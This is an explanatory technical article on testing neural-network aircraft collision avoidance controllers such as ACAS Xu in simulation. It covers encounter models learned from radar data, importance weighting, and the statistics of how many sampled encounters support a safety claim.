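# Testing neural network controllers on sampled encounters, and the case that the sample is representative

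## Why learned controllers are tested on a sample of encounters

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely, issues a manoeuvre that should prevent it. It is the last layer of protection in the air. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), it acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision, after flight planning, air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have all failed to keep two aircraft apart.

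Over the past decade researchers have experimented with using neural networks as the controller, the part of such a system that turns the measured situation into an action. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes until the function's outputs match a large set of examples. The function contains no rules that an inspector could read and approve. Developers therefore test it in simulation on a finite set of traffic situations and use the results to argue that it will be safe in service. Developers of automated cars do much the same, but aviation is the better case to study because its engineers have been building statistical models of such situations since the 1980s.

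### One encounter, flown twice

The simplest simulation has two aircraft, the ownship, which carries the avoidance system, and an intruder. An encounter is a short episode in which the two come close, described by their trajectories over time.

In an invented encounter, the ownship flies north and the intruder flies east, both at the same altitude and at 200 feet per second. Each starts 12,000 feet from the point where their paths cross. In the first run there is no avoidance system, and both aircraft reach the crossing point after 60 seconds. The simulator logs a near mid-air collision (NMAC), meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. In the second run the system commands a left turn of 1.5 degrees per second from second 20 to second 40. This turns the ownship 30 degrees to the left, and it passes behind the intruder.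 The aircraft come no closer than about 2,100 feet, so there is no NMAC.

Simulations use a near mid-air collision (NMAC) as a proxy for a collision because it is easy to compute. The simulator can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision.

During the second run the controller produced about sixty outputs, one each second, counting those that were to do nothing. Every turn changed the distance and angle to the intruder, and so changed the next input. A test with this feedback is called a closed-loop test. In the cycle described by Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), the simulation moves the aircraft forward, uses models of the sensors and the avoidance algorithm to determine whether a command goes out, and tracks the outcome. An open-loop check covers a single evaluation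 of the controller. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the example of a rule that the controller must command a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A controller can satisfy many such rules and still end in an NMAC, because a later advisory may undo an earlier one and the rules leave out how the aircraft responds. Small differences also grow over the course of an encounter. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) plots one encounter flown by two versions of the same system. Both turned the ownship left, one slightly sooner, and only the later turn led to an NMAC.

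Flying each encounter with and without the system gives the risk ratio, the standard measure of benefit. It is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose that 10,000 equally likely encounters produce 400 NMACs with no system on board. With the system, 45 of those remain and 5 new ones appear, in encounters where the aircraft would have missed each other had nobody manoeuvred. The risk ratio is 50 divided by 400, or 0.125, which is an eightfold reduction in risk. Katz and colleagues report about the same reduction from modelling studies of TCAS, the system that large airliners carry today, when one of the two aircraft has it, and a reduction by a factor of roughly 62 when both have it and respond. The ratio does not show how many of the remaining NMACs are new. Bak and Tran object to it for this reason, since a system can score well and still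 cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### The ACAS Xu table and the networks trained to replace it

TCAS follows hand-written rules, while its successor, the ACAS X family, uses a computer-optimised table of numbers. The designers describe the problem as a Markov decision process: the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or penalty for each outcome. Collisions carry a large penalty, and alerts carry a small one to discourage unnecessary alerts. An algorithm called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of collision to compute the expected total reward for every action in every state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the action with the highest expected total reward.

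ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Unlike TCAS, it can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and its table for turns has seven state variables. Bak and Tran take the ranges below from the networks' training data.

| State variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Angle to the intruder, from the ownship's heading | full circle |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | full circle |
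| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
| Previous advisory | five values |

The sixth variable reduces all the vertical motion to one number, which keeps the table small enough for a computer to optimise. The five actions are "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

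Even so, the table is enormous. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) start with hundreds of gigabytes of output and shrink it by a factor of 180 by thinning out the grid where the scores vary smoothly. The remaining grid has 120 million states with five scores each, so it holds 600 million numbers and takes up over 2 gigabytes. That is too much for certified avionics, and certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the aim was a version small enough for old equipment, which meant under about 120 megabytes. Memory is still tight. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) give 512 megabytes for the latest variants of one maker's flight management computer.

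Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen first tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table on the best action in more than 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and differed in about 2% of states. Part of the improvement came from the training objective. In many states the best and second-best actions have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error can swap them and change the manoeuvre. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the best action's score or raised another's. The single network took fifty times as long to run as the table, so they split it into 45 small ones, one for each combination of the nine vertical times and five previous advisories.

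These networks were research prototypes. Julian and his co-authors described neural networks in certified, safety-critical avionics as unprecedented, and the ACAS X that regulators have accepted uses the table. Mathematicians and computer scientists have long used the networks as a test problem, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ten open-loop properties of the 45 networks among its benchmarks. The networks are useful for studying test methods because so many people have examined the same controller in so many different ways.

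### Why nobody can run every encounter

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen compared their network with the table at all 120 million grid points. But five of the seven inputs are continuous, so aircraft can be in states between grid points. For those states, the table returns the scores of the nearest grid point, while the network computes new scores, so agreement at the grid points does not guarantee agreement between them. Testing on a much finer grid is impractical. Dividing each continuous input into only 1,000 steps gives 10¹⁵ combinations for each of the 45 networks, and a machine that evaluates a million combinations per second would need about 1,400 years to check them all.

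Faster hardware could reduce that, but it would do little about the second difficulty, which is that an encounter is a sequence. Suppose the starting positions and speeds are fixed, and the intruder chooses among five accelerations each second for 50 seconds. It then has 5⁵⁰ possible histories, or about 9 × 10³⁴. Simulating them all at a billion encounters per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years, and would cover only one starting geometry, with perfect sensors and no variation in how the ownship responds.

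The count is inflated, because many of those histories leave the intruder in almost the same place. Dynamic programming depends on this overlap. The algorithm that produced the table works through states instead of listing histories, which it can do because the model behind the table assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In a realistic simulation, what happens next also depends on earlier events. The tracking software blends the latest measurement with earlier ones, and a pilot may respond late to an advisory issued some seconds before. Merging the histories would therefore require simplifying the tracking software and the pilot's response.

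Enumeration does work if the problem is simplified enough. Christensen and colleagues use two open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for turns (HCAS) and one for climbs and descents (VCAS), which they describe as proofs of concept. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which removes two state variables. Its 40 networks have 53,792 grid points each, about 2.2 million in all, and the nine VCAS networks have just over 4 million each, about 36 million in all. The researchers ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point and checks the stored corrections before using the network. On the grid, the networks and corrections together reproduce the original table exactly, but this does not show that the table itself keeps aircraft apart. For the full operating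 range of ACAS Xu, the researchers estimate that each network would have to cover about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in HCAS.

Bak and Tran apply the rounding idea to the closed loop. They round the state to a grid before the network runs, so the network can receive only finitely many inputs. They then work backwards from every possible NMAC to see whether any path leads there from outside the system's range. They first used a coarse grid, which divided the possible NMACs into 1,267,200 cases, and found collisions. The method covers the whole range of speeds and angles, but it assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect and the ownship obeys every advisory at once. Because the intruder only flies straight, it has one possible history from each starting point instead of 9 × 10³⁴.

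For manoeuvring intruders, noisy sensors and human pilots, testers resort to a sample of encounters. Julian, Lopez and colleagues ran 1.5 million encounters, and the 2018 study later used 10 million. Neither number comes close to covering every possibility, and Christensen and colleagues state that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over the complete input space. A sample can instead support a claim about how often failures occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from searching for the most likely failure, and gives acceptance and certification as the reason for estimating it.

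### The argument from test to operation

A failure rate in a simulator is a fact about the simulator. To turn it into a statement about aircraft in service takes an argument, which is easiest to see with the two quantities side by side. The risk per encounter in operation is

R = Σ p(e) · h(e),

where the sum runs over all possible encounters e. Here p(e) is the frequency of encounter e in service, and h(e) is the chance that it ends in an NMAC when the system is on board. The frequencies p make up the operational distribution, which nobody knows exactly. The test computes

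T = (1/N) Σ w(eᵢ) · s(eᵢ),

where the sum runs over the N encounters in the encounter set, the finite collection that testers actually simulate. The result s(eᵢ) is 1 if the simulated run ended in an NMAC and 0 if it did not.

Testers weight each encounter by w because NMACs are rare. If one encounter in a billion ends in an NMAC, as in an illustration from Katz and colleagues, a plain random sample needs billions of runs to give a reliable estimate of the NMAC rate. Testers therefore draw dangerous encounters more often than they occur and count each one for less. The encounter model, m, is a probability distribution over encounters that is meant to describe real traffic. The test distribution, q, is the one testers actually draw from. An encounter's importance weight is w = m/q, so an encounter drawn 100 times as often as it would be under m counts for a hundredth as much.

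The step from T to R then rests on five premises.

1. The encounter model matches operational frequencies. The probabilities m(e) are close to p(e), at least for the encounters that contribute most to the risk.
2. The weights correctly undo any oversampling. The testers know q, have computed m/q properly, and have left no possible failure with zero chance of being drawn.
3. The sample is large enough. With N encounters, T lies close to the value that an unlimited number of runs would give, and the testers can state how close.
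4. The simulator reproduces sensors, vehicles and people. A simulated encounter ends in an NMAC about as often as the same encounter would in the air. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, name the sources of difficulty: noisy sensors, and variation in how pilots and aircraft behave.
5. The controller and its traffic stay as tested. The software in service is the software from the simulation, and neither the mix of aircraft nor the way they fly has shifted since.

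If all five premises hold, we can conclude, with a stated level of confidence, that the probability of an NMAC per encounter in service is no higher than a stated figure. For a claimed risk ratio, the premises must hold both for the runs with the system and for the runs without it.

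## How encounter models turn recorded traffic into test encounters

Whether an encounter model matches operational frequencies depends on how its makers turned recorded traffic into a probability distribution. Replaying the recordings would be simpler, but Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) point out in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that the recordings contain too few NMACs for a safety study, which needs millions of test cases. The team, at the US government-funded research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, therefore used radar recordings to learn how aircraft fly when they come near each other, and generated new encounters with the same statistics.

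Older models put tighter limits on how aircraft could move. In the 1980s the research organisation MITRE built one for the approval of TCAS, using 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites. It included only vertical motion. Later international models added turns, but each aircraft could make only one turn and one change of vertical rate per encounter. The Lincoln team often found several manoeuvres in real tracks. Repeated manoeuvres matter because an avoidance system's tracking software lags behind an intruder that keeps changing course. The Lincoln models let turn rate and vertical rate change every second.

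### From radar returns to encounters

The same team describes the method in full in a technical report, *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008). The data cover about 24 million flight hours, recorded by more than 120 radars across the United States between 1 December 2007 and 31 August 2008.

Each radar reports an aircraft's position every 5 to 12 seconds. Software joins the reports into tracks and searches for pairs of aircraft that came close, using a looser version of TCAS's rule for declaring a threat. Few of the resulting encounters would end in an NMAC. The modellers keep the harmless ones too, so that tests can reveal NMACs that the avoidance system causes.

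A coarse search found 5.16 million candidate pairs of aircraft, and stricter tests reduced these to 943,386. The team set aside pairs in which both pilots were flying visually without air traffic control, because those belong in a different model, which left 599,794. It then removed 125,003 formation flights, 10,940 approaches to parallel runways and 51,984 encounters in airspace reserved for special uses such as military exercises, leaving 411,867 encounters.

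The tracks also need cleaning. The software deletes impossible points, such as a jump that implies more than 800 knots, smooths the rest and interpolates to give one position per second. Mistakes at this stage put false flights into the model. In *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues (2013) show a track in which the radar lost an aircraft for more than 600 seconds, and interpolation added about 50 nautical miles of flight that never happened. In another, the tracker started on one aircraft and finished on a different one. Their version of the software cuts tracks at such points.

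The model should describe flight without any avoidance system, so that testers can add the one they want to test, but some of the aircraft recorded in the 2008 data carried TCAS. The radar data did not show which ones, and removing the effects of TCAS by hand was impractical for hundreds of thousands of encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected little bias, because American pilots followed relatively few TCAS advisories and many pilots would have seen and avoided the other aircraft anyway. Any bias probably makes the model generate too few NMACs, because successful avoidance increases the recorded miss distances it learns from.

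Sixteen variables then describe each encounter:

| What the variables describe | Variables |
|---|---|
| The setting | altitude layer, class of airspace |
| Each of the two aircraft | whether it uses an individual radar code, initial airspeed, acceleration, vertical rate, turn rate |
| The moment of closest approach | horizontal and vertical miss distance, angle between the headings, whether the second aircraft is in front or behind |

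The vertical rates and turn rates can change during the encounter, while the other twelve variables stay fixed. The modellers sort every value into a bin and count how often each bin occurs. Airspeed bins, for instance, are 100 knots wide. Horizontal miss distance has only four bins, and the closest runs from 0 to 0.1 nautical miles (about 608 feet), which includes the NMAC limit of 500 feet. The model draws specific distances evenly from within a bin, so about 82% of the draws from the closest bin fall under 500 feet, regardless of the radar counts.

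### Two networks of small tables

A single table with the probability of every combination of sixteen variables would be far too large to fill from data. A Bayesian network replaces it with many small tables. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs to it from every variable on which it directly depends, called its parents. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of the entries:

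P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

This network provides the initial state of an encounter, and a dynamic Bayesian network models how that state changes. The dynamic network contains each changing variable twice, for the present second and the next, and its tables give the probability of each possible next value. Like the model behind the ACAS Xu table, it assumes that the next state depends only on the present one.

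The following example and its numbers are invented. It has one aircraft, two altitude layers and three kinds of vertical motion. The aircraft starts in the low layer with probability 0.7 and in the high layer with probability 0.3.

| Table row | Climbing | Level | Descending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state, low layer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Initial state, high layer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Next second, if now climbing | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
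| Next second, if now level | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Next second, if now descending | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

To generate a trajectory, the computer draws random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first is 0.42, the aircraft is in the low layer, because 0.42 is below 0.7. In the low layer's row, numbers up to 0.25 mean climbing, those from 0.25 to 0.75 mean level flight, and the rest mean descending, so a second draw of 0.81 starts the aircraft in a descent. The probability of this initial state is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The computer then uses the bottom row, where numbers up to 0.05 mean levelling off. Draws of 0.37, 0.90 and 0.02 give two more seconds of descent and then level flight. With a 0.05 chance of levelling off each second, a descent lasts 20 seconds on average.

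The arrow from layer to vertical motion matters because the probability of a descent depends on the layer. Over both layers, the aircraft starts in a descent with probability 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.205. If the layer and the motion were drawn independently, the probability of an aircraft being both high and descending would be 0.3 × 0.205, or about 6%, instead of the correct 0.3 × 0.10, or 3%. In the real models, independent draws would produce aircraft that climb fast and turn sharply at the same time, which real aircraft rarely do.

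The real tables come directly from the counts. For the higher aircraft of a pair, flying between 1,000 and 3,000 feet above the ground, Kochenderfer and colleagues counted about 7.72 million seconds that began in level flight. They define level flight as a vertical rate within 400 feet per minute of zero. In 99.66% of those seconds, the aircraft was still level one second later. At that rate, the aircraft has about a 15% chance of leaving level flight at some point in a 50-second encounter.

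A network with too few arrows misses real relationships, and one with too many has tables that there isn't enough data to fill. In the team's overview article, a network for uncorrelated traffic needs 16 numbers if it has no arrows and 7,651,840 if it has every possible arrow. The team chose one that needs 9,296 because it scored best on a measure of how probable the recorded data would be under each structure, which penalises arrows the data cannot support. For the 2013 model, each of the two networks had 2,097,152 possible structures, too many to check them all, so Weinert and colleagues checked about 20% for the initial-state network and 14% for the network that models changes.

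The modellers add 1 to every count before computing probabilities, so combinations that never occurred in the recordings can still appear in the sample, but only within the limits of the bins. The 2008 model starts every aircraft at between 50 and 600 knots, so no sample from it, however large, includes an encounter that starts near the top of the ACAS Xu speed range (about 710 knots).

### Putting the two aircraft in the same sky

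The networks give the aircraft's movements but not their starting positions. For traffic under air traffic control, the model finds these positions by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. It samples the miss distances and the angle between the headings along with the other variables. The simulator flies each aircraft separately for 40 seconds, then shifts and rotates the two paths so that their closest approach has the sampled miss distances and angle. The encounter runs for another 10 seconds, in case an avoidance manoeuvre delays the closest approach.

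Suppose again that the ownship flies north and the intruder east, both at 200 feet per second, and that the model has drawn a horizontal miss distance of 300 feet. Seen from the ownship, the intruder moves south-east. At the closest point, the line between the aircraft must be at right angles to that relative motion, or they would still be getting closer. The intruder must therefore be 300 feet north-east or south-west of the ownship, which means 212 feet along each axis. If the model drew "in front" for the "in front or behind" variable, the intruder is to the north-east, 212 feet ahead of the ownship and 212 feet to its right.

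Some pairs of aircraft fly nearly parallel and approach each other very slowly, so they are already near each other 40 seconds before their closest approach. A test that began there would give the avoidance system no chance to act early. For these pairs, the simulator extends the paths backwards, without turns, until the aircraft are far enough apart.

### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

The model described so far is a correlated encounter model. It applies when both aircraft carry transponders, which reply to radar with a code and an altitude, and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. A controller who sees a conflict coming may already have told one pilot to level off or turn, so what one aircraft does depends on the other. In an uncorrelated encounter, nobody has intervened, and either two pilots flying by sight accidentally enter each other's path or one aircraft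 has no transponder.

A correlated model must be trained on recorded pairs, while an uncorrelated model needs only single tracks, since the simulator can draw the two trajectories independently. Weinert and colleagues used four weeks of radar data from 2010, one each from March, June, September and December. The data came from 229 radars covering the contiguous United States, Alaska, Hawaii, part of the Caribbean and nearby waters. After cleaning, about 2.3 million tracks and 295,000 flight hours remained, all from aircraft transmitting 1200, the shared transponder code for visual flight. These aircraft also represent conventional aircraft without transponders, for which radar usually cannot measure altitude.

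For an uncorrelated pair, the model surrounds the ownship with an imaginary cylinder, for example one with a radius of 5 nautical miles. The intruder enters at a random point on the surface, and the run ends when the intruder leaves the cylinder or an NMAC occurs. The miss distance therefore results from the random geometry, whereas in the correlated model it must be estimated from radar data. Fast aircraft meet more traffic per hour than slow ones, and importance weights correct for this.

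The wrong model changes the kind of danger in the test. Suppose an air traffic controller has told a climbing aircraft to level off 1,000 feet below another. An uncorrelated model does not account for the instruction, so in many of its draws the aircraft keeps climbing through the other's altitude. The test set then has too many NMACs and too few of the near-level passes that dominate controlled traffic. Conversely, a correlated model applied to two pilots flying by sight builds in separation that nobody is providing. Visual traffic also manoeuvres more than airliners do, so the test would be too easy on both counts.

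In the 2008 correlated model, the search for the best network found links between the two aircraft's types, initial speeds and initial vertical rates in controlled traffic. But the dynamic network has no arrow from one aircraft to the other, so once the encounter has begun, each aircraft's next move depends only on its own motion and the altitude layer. The model can reflect the results of a controller's earlier instructions through the starting state and the miss distances, but it cannot represent a controller who turns one aircraft because the other has just started to climb.

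### Comparing the sample with the radar

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared sampled encounters with recorded ones on two features that the model does not contain. Agreement on the variables in the model's tables would prove little, since the tables come from counts of the recorded encounters. The first feature was whether the aircraft pass through each other's altitude, because TCAS handles these crossing encounters differently from others. The second was whether the aircraft close slowly, which is known to make TCAS less effective.

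| Feature | In the radar data | In 10,000 generated encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing encounters | 12.46% | 11.42% |
| Slow-closing encounters | 0.34% | 0.56% |

The team concluded that the model realistically reflects the airspace. The crossing rates are close, but with 10,000 draws, chance alone would usually move the first figure by only about 0.3 percentage points and the second by less than 0.1, so both gaps are probably real. The model produces slow-closing encounters about 1.6 times as often as they occurred, which would make TCAS look slightly worse in a test than it is. The team also compared the model with the same recordings used to train it, and neither feature shows whether the NMACs themselves are realistic.

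Errors build up as a generated trajectory gets longer, especially in airspeed, because the model draws accelerations and the simulator adds them up. Without a correction, some aircraft would slow down to negative speeds. Weinert and colleagues generated 100,000 tracks of 600 seconds and used a statistical test to see when the distribution of each variable no longer matched the recorded one. Airspeed stopped matching first, after 166 seconds. When they discarded every track whose speed fell below zero or rose above 300 knots, the limit rose to 287 seconds. But the discarded tracks are the ones with strong accelerations, so the remaining sample contains too few of those.

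With so many tracks, trivial differences become statistically significant, so the researchers deliberately made the test less sensitive by reducing the sample size in the formula, to about 180 for the eight airspeed bins. Small mismatches may therefore exist well before 166 seconds. This leaves a good margin for a collision avoidance system that acts in the final minute, but less for systems that steer drones clear of traffic much earlier. In the team's simulations with non-manoeuvring aircraft, a cylinder of 4 nautical miles required tracks that stay valid for 165 seconds. One of 8 nautical miles required 325 seconds, which is longer than the model's tracks stay valid even after the discards.

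### Aircraft with few recorded flights, or none

The 2008 radar data contained few, if any, unmanned aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected the model to fit drones that file flight plans and obey air traffic controllers like any other aircraft, but warned that it would need adjustments for other drones. One adjustment is to prescribe the drone's trajectory and draw only the intruder from the model. The tester cannot just overwrite one aircraft's values, because the other's depend on them. If aircraft tend to meet others of similar speed, for instance, a slow drone should meet slower traffic. The simplest remedy is to draw complete encounters until one matches the drone, which can take many draws when the tester fixes several variables.

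The modellers looked for new data on other aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Technical Documentation* describes nine networks for gliders, balloons, ultralights and airships, built from more than 96,000 tracks. Other models use less data. The model of air ambulance helicopters is based on 758 flight hours by a single Massachusetts operator, and the laboratory warns against using it for other helicopters. The model of recreational drones is based on flight logs that hobbyists uploaded to a website that has since closed.

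Too little commercial small-drone traffic had been recorded to learn from, so the model for these drones uses maps to generate flights along pipelines, power lines and other things that an operator might inspect or photograph. Maps do not show how often drones will fly these routes, at what height or at what time of day, so the modellers relied on judgement for those frequencies. The laboratory also treats encounters with small drones as uncorrelated, because no traffic management service for them was in wide operation as of October 2019. That assumption will fail if such services start to separate drones from other traffic.

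Defining a failure also takes judgement. A near-miss limit of 500 by 100 feet is of little use for two drones the size of dinner plates. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2023), its researchers proposed a limit of 50 by 15 feet for small drones, and RTCA, the body that drafts US avionics standards, adopted it for the small-drone version of ACAS X.

Traffic is plentiful near airports, but it follows runways and procedures that a general model does not distinguish. The laboratory's terminal-area model, released in 2022, therefore relates aircraft trajectories to the airfield as well as to each other. An RTCA committee set its scope and main assumptions. At least one aircraft must be landing or taking off in a straight line, while the other can be landing, taking off or passing through. The model excludes curved approaches, however common they are at a given airport.

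Urban air mobility, meaning air taxis and similar low-altitude flights over cities, is the extreme case because the model has to describe traffic that barely exists. The model samples features of a flight, mostly take-offs and landings, and an optimisation program computes a smooth path that fits them. The resulting trajectory is physically possible, but nobody can yet compare its frequency with real traffic. The laboratory's list of which model suits which pair of aircraft has a question mark for every pairing with an air taxi.

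Although newer kinds of generator exist, including neural networks, MIT Lincoln Laboratory has stayed with Bayesian networks since 2008, partly because standards bodies wanted a model they could understand. An engineer can read a Bayesian network's tables of conditional probabilities and challenge individual numbers, which is especially useful when a number is a guess.

### Scenarios from recorded driving

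Developers of automated cars also extract test cases from traffic filmed from drones and roadside masts or recorded by sensors on cars. Software searches the tracks for defined events such as cut-ins, in which a car changes lanes into the gap ahead of another. Engineers describe each cut-in by the speeds of both cars, the gap between them when the lane change begins, and how long the change takes. They fit a joint distribution to the recorded values and draw new cut-ins from it. As with aircraft, the distribution must preserve the links between variables. Drivers accept gaps of five metres in a traffic jam, and drawing speed and gap separately would also produce five-metre gaps at 130 kilometres per hour.

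Road scenarios also need a layout of lanes, junctions and lines of sight, so a distribution fitted on motorways gives little information about city streets. Road users also react to each other constantly. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, a real driver behind it would brake too, but a replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits the simulated car. Simulators therefore often replace the recorded vehicles with models of how drivers respond, and the test's realism then depends on those models.

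### Encounters built by hand

A tester can also skip the traffic data and design the encounters directly, for example by choosing a list of speeds and approach angles and spreading the miss distances evenly. Suppose the horizontal miss distance is uniform between 0 and 3,000 feet and the vertical one is independently uniform between 0 and 600 feet. Without an avoidance system, one encounter in 36 (500/3,000 × 100/600) is an NMAC. Doubling the horizontal range halves that rate. The rate therefore depends on the ranges the tester chose and doesn't measure how often aircraft actually come that close.

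The risk ratio might seem safer, since it compares two runs of the same encounters. But it too depends on the mix. In this invented case, two avoidance systems each face intruders that fly level and intruders that climb:

| | NMACs remaining, level intruder | NMACs remaining, climbing intruder | Risk ratio, traffic mix | Risk ratio, hand-built mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5% | 40% | 0.085 | 0.225 |
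| System B | 10% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.15 |

In the traffic mix, 90% of the NMACs that occur without a system involve a level intruder, compared with half in the hand-built mix. System A performs better on the traffic mix, and system B performs better on the hand-built one. Developers make design decisions from such comparisons. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that Stanford researchers simulated close encounters between a drone and a crewed aircraft, and found advice to change speed less safe and less efficient than advice to turn, climb or descend. An RTCA committee then left speed advice out of a collision avoidance system for helicopters and air taxis.

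Hand-built sets are useful because they need no traffic data, can include rare cases on purpose, and can be repeated exactly. For instance, the 50 sample encounters that Lincoln Laboratory distributes with its 2008 model let other teams check that their simulators produce the same trajectories. A set with evenly spread miss distances can also yield a risk estimate if the tester can calculate each encounter's probability under an encounter model and apply importance weights. Without a model, the result describes only the encounters in the set.

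## How many simulated encounters are enough

Once testers can draw encounters from a model, they need only more computing time to enlarge the encounter set. The number of encounters they need depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out. This number is simplest to calculate when the controller never fails during the test.

### Tests with no failures, and tests with a few

Suppose a controller flies n random encounters from an encounter model without an NMAC. If its true probability of failure is p per encounter, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

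(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Finding no NMACs in 1.5 million encounters, the number that Julian, Lopez and colleagues simulated, would put the limit at 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one NMAC in 500,000 encounters.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean result. The probability that the rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

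Most simulations of collision avoidance do produce some NMACs. For k NMACs in n encounters, the exact binomial interval applies the same reasoning in both directions. Its upper end is the p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the p at which k or more would:

upper end: Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing over i from 0 to k

lower end: Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing over i from k to n

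C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n, and a computer solves both equations numerically. If k is 0, the lower end is simply zero. For 50 NMACs in 10,000 encounters, the interval runs from 0.37% to 0.66%. For 1.5 million encounters it looks like this:

| NMACs observed | Estimate, per million encounters | 95% interval, per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 to 3.7 |
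| 10 | 6.7 | 3.2 to 12.3 |
| 100 | 67 | 54 to 81 |

The relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures, k. The standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, so 100 NMACs give a standard error of about 10% of the estimate, regardless of how many encounters ended without one.

A tester therefore needs at least 3 billion plain samples, all without an NMAC, to claim a probability of 10⁻⁹. A controller with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ would pass that test only one time in twenty, and one that is ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Measuring the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 NMACs, and so 100 billion encounters, which would take three years to simulate at a thousand encounters per second. Oversampling dangerous encounters sharply reduces these numbers, but the encounters then carry unequal weights, so the formulas above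 no longer apply unchanged.

### What the bound assumes

The formulas assume that the encounters are independent draws. Testers can easily meet this assumption with a random number generator, provided they count each independently drawn encounter as one trial. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that successive decisions by a car's software may depend on each other, so treating them as independent is an approximation at best. Likewise, the sixty outputs of an avoidance system during one encounter count as one trial. Flying each of 15,000 geometries 100 times with different sensor noise also does not produce 1.5 million independent encounters. If the noise rarely changes the outcome, the upper limit on the failure probability after a test with no failures is closer to 3/15,000 than to 3/1,500,000.

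They also assume that the controller doesn't change during testing. If developers adjust the network halfway through, there is no single p to estimate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the software version that produced them.

The third assumption concerns the test distribution, since p is an average over the encounters that the model generates. Suppose very fast intruders appear in one encounter in 10,000. A test of 1.5 million encounters with no failures then includes only about 150 very fast intruders, so the upper limit on the failure rate for that group is 3/150, or 2%. The controller could fail against one in fifty of these intruders without contradicting the overall limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

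The bound depends only on the total probability of the failures, so it holds whether they occupy one large region or thousands of thin slivers. It is therefore valid even for a neural network whose advisories change abruptly from one state to the next. But the bound does not show where the remaining failures are, and a random sample can miss them altogether, as it did with the ACAS Xu networks.

### Two controllers on the same encounters

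Developers often want to know whether a new version is safer than the old one, which is a different problem from measuring either rate. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) compared two versions of TCAS. The new version changed how the system reverses an advisory that has stopped working, because the old version had a weakness there that probably contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. It also replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with "Level Off, Level Off", because pilots had sometimes done the opposite of what the old wording meant. The study ran both versions on the same 500,000 weighted encounters from the 2008 correlated model.

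| Situation | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| Both have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| The intruder has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% |

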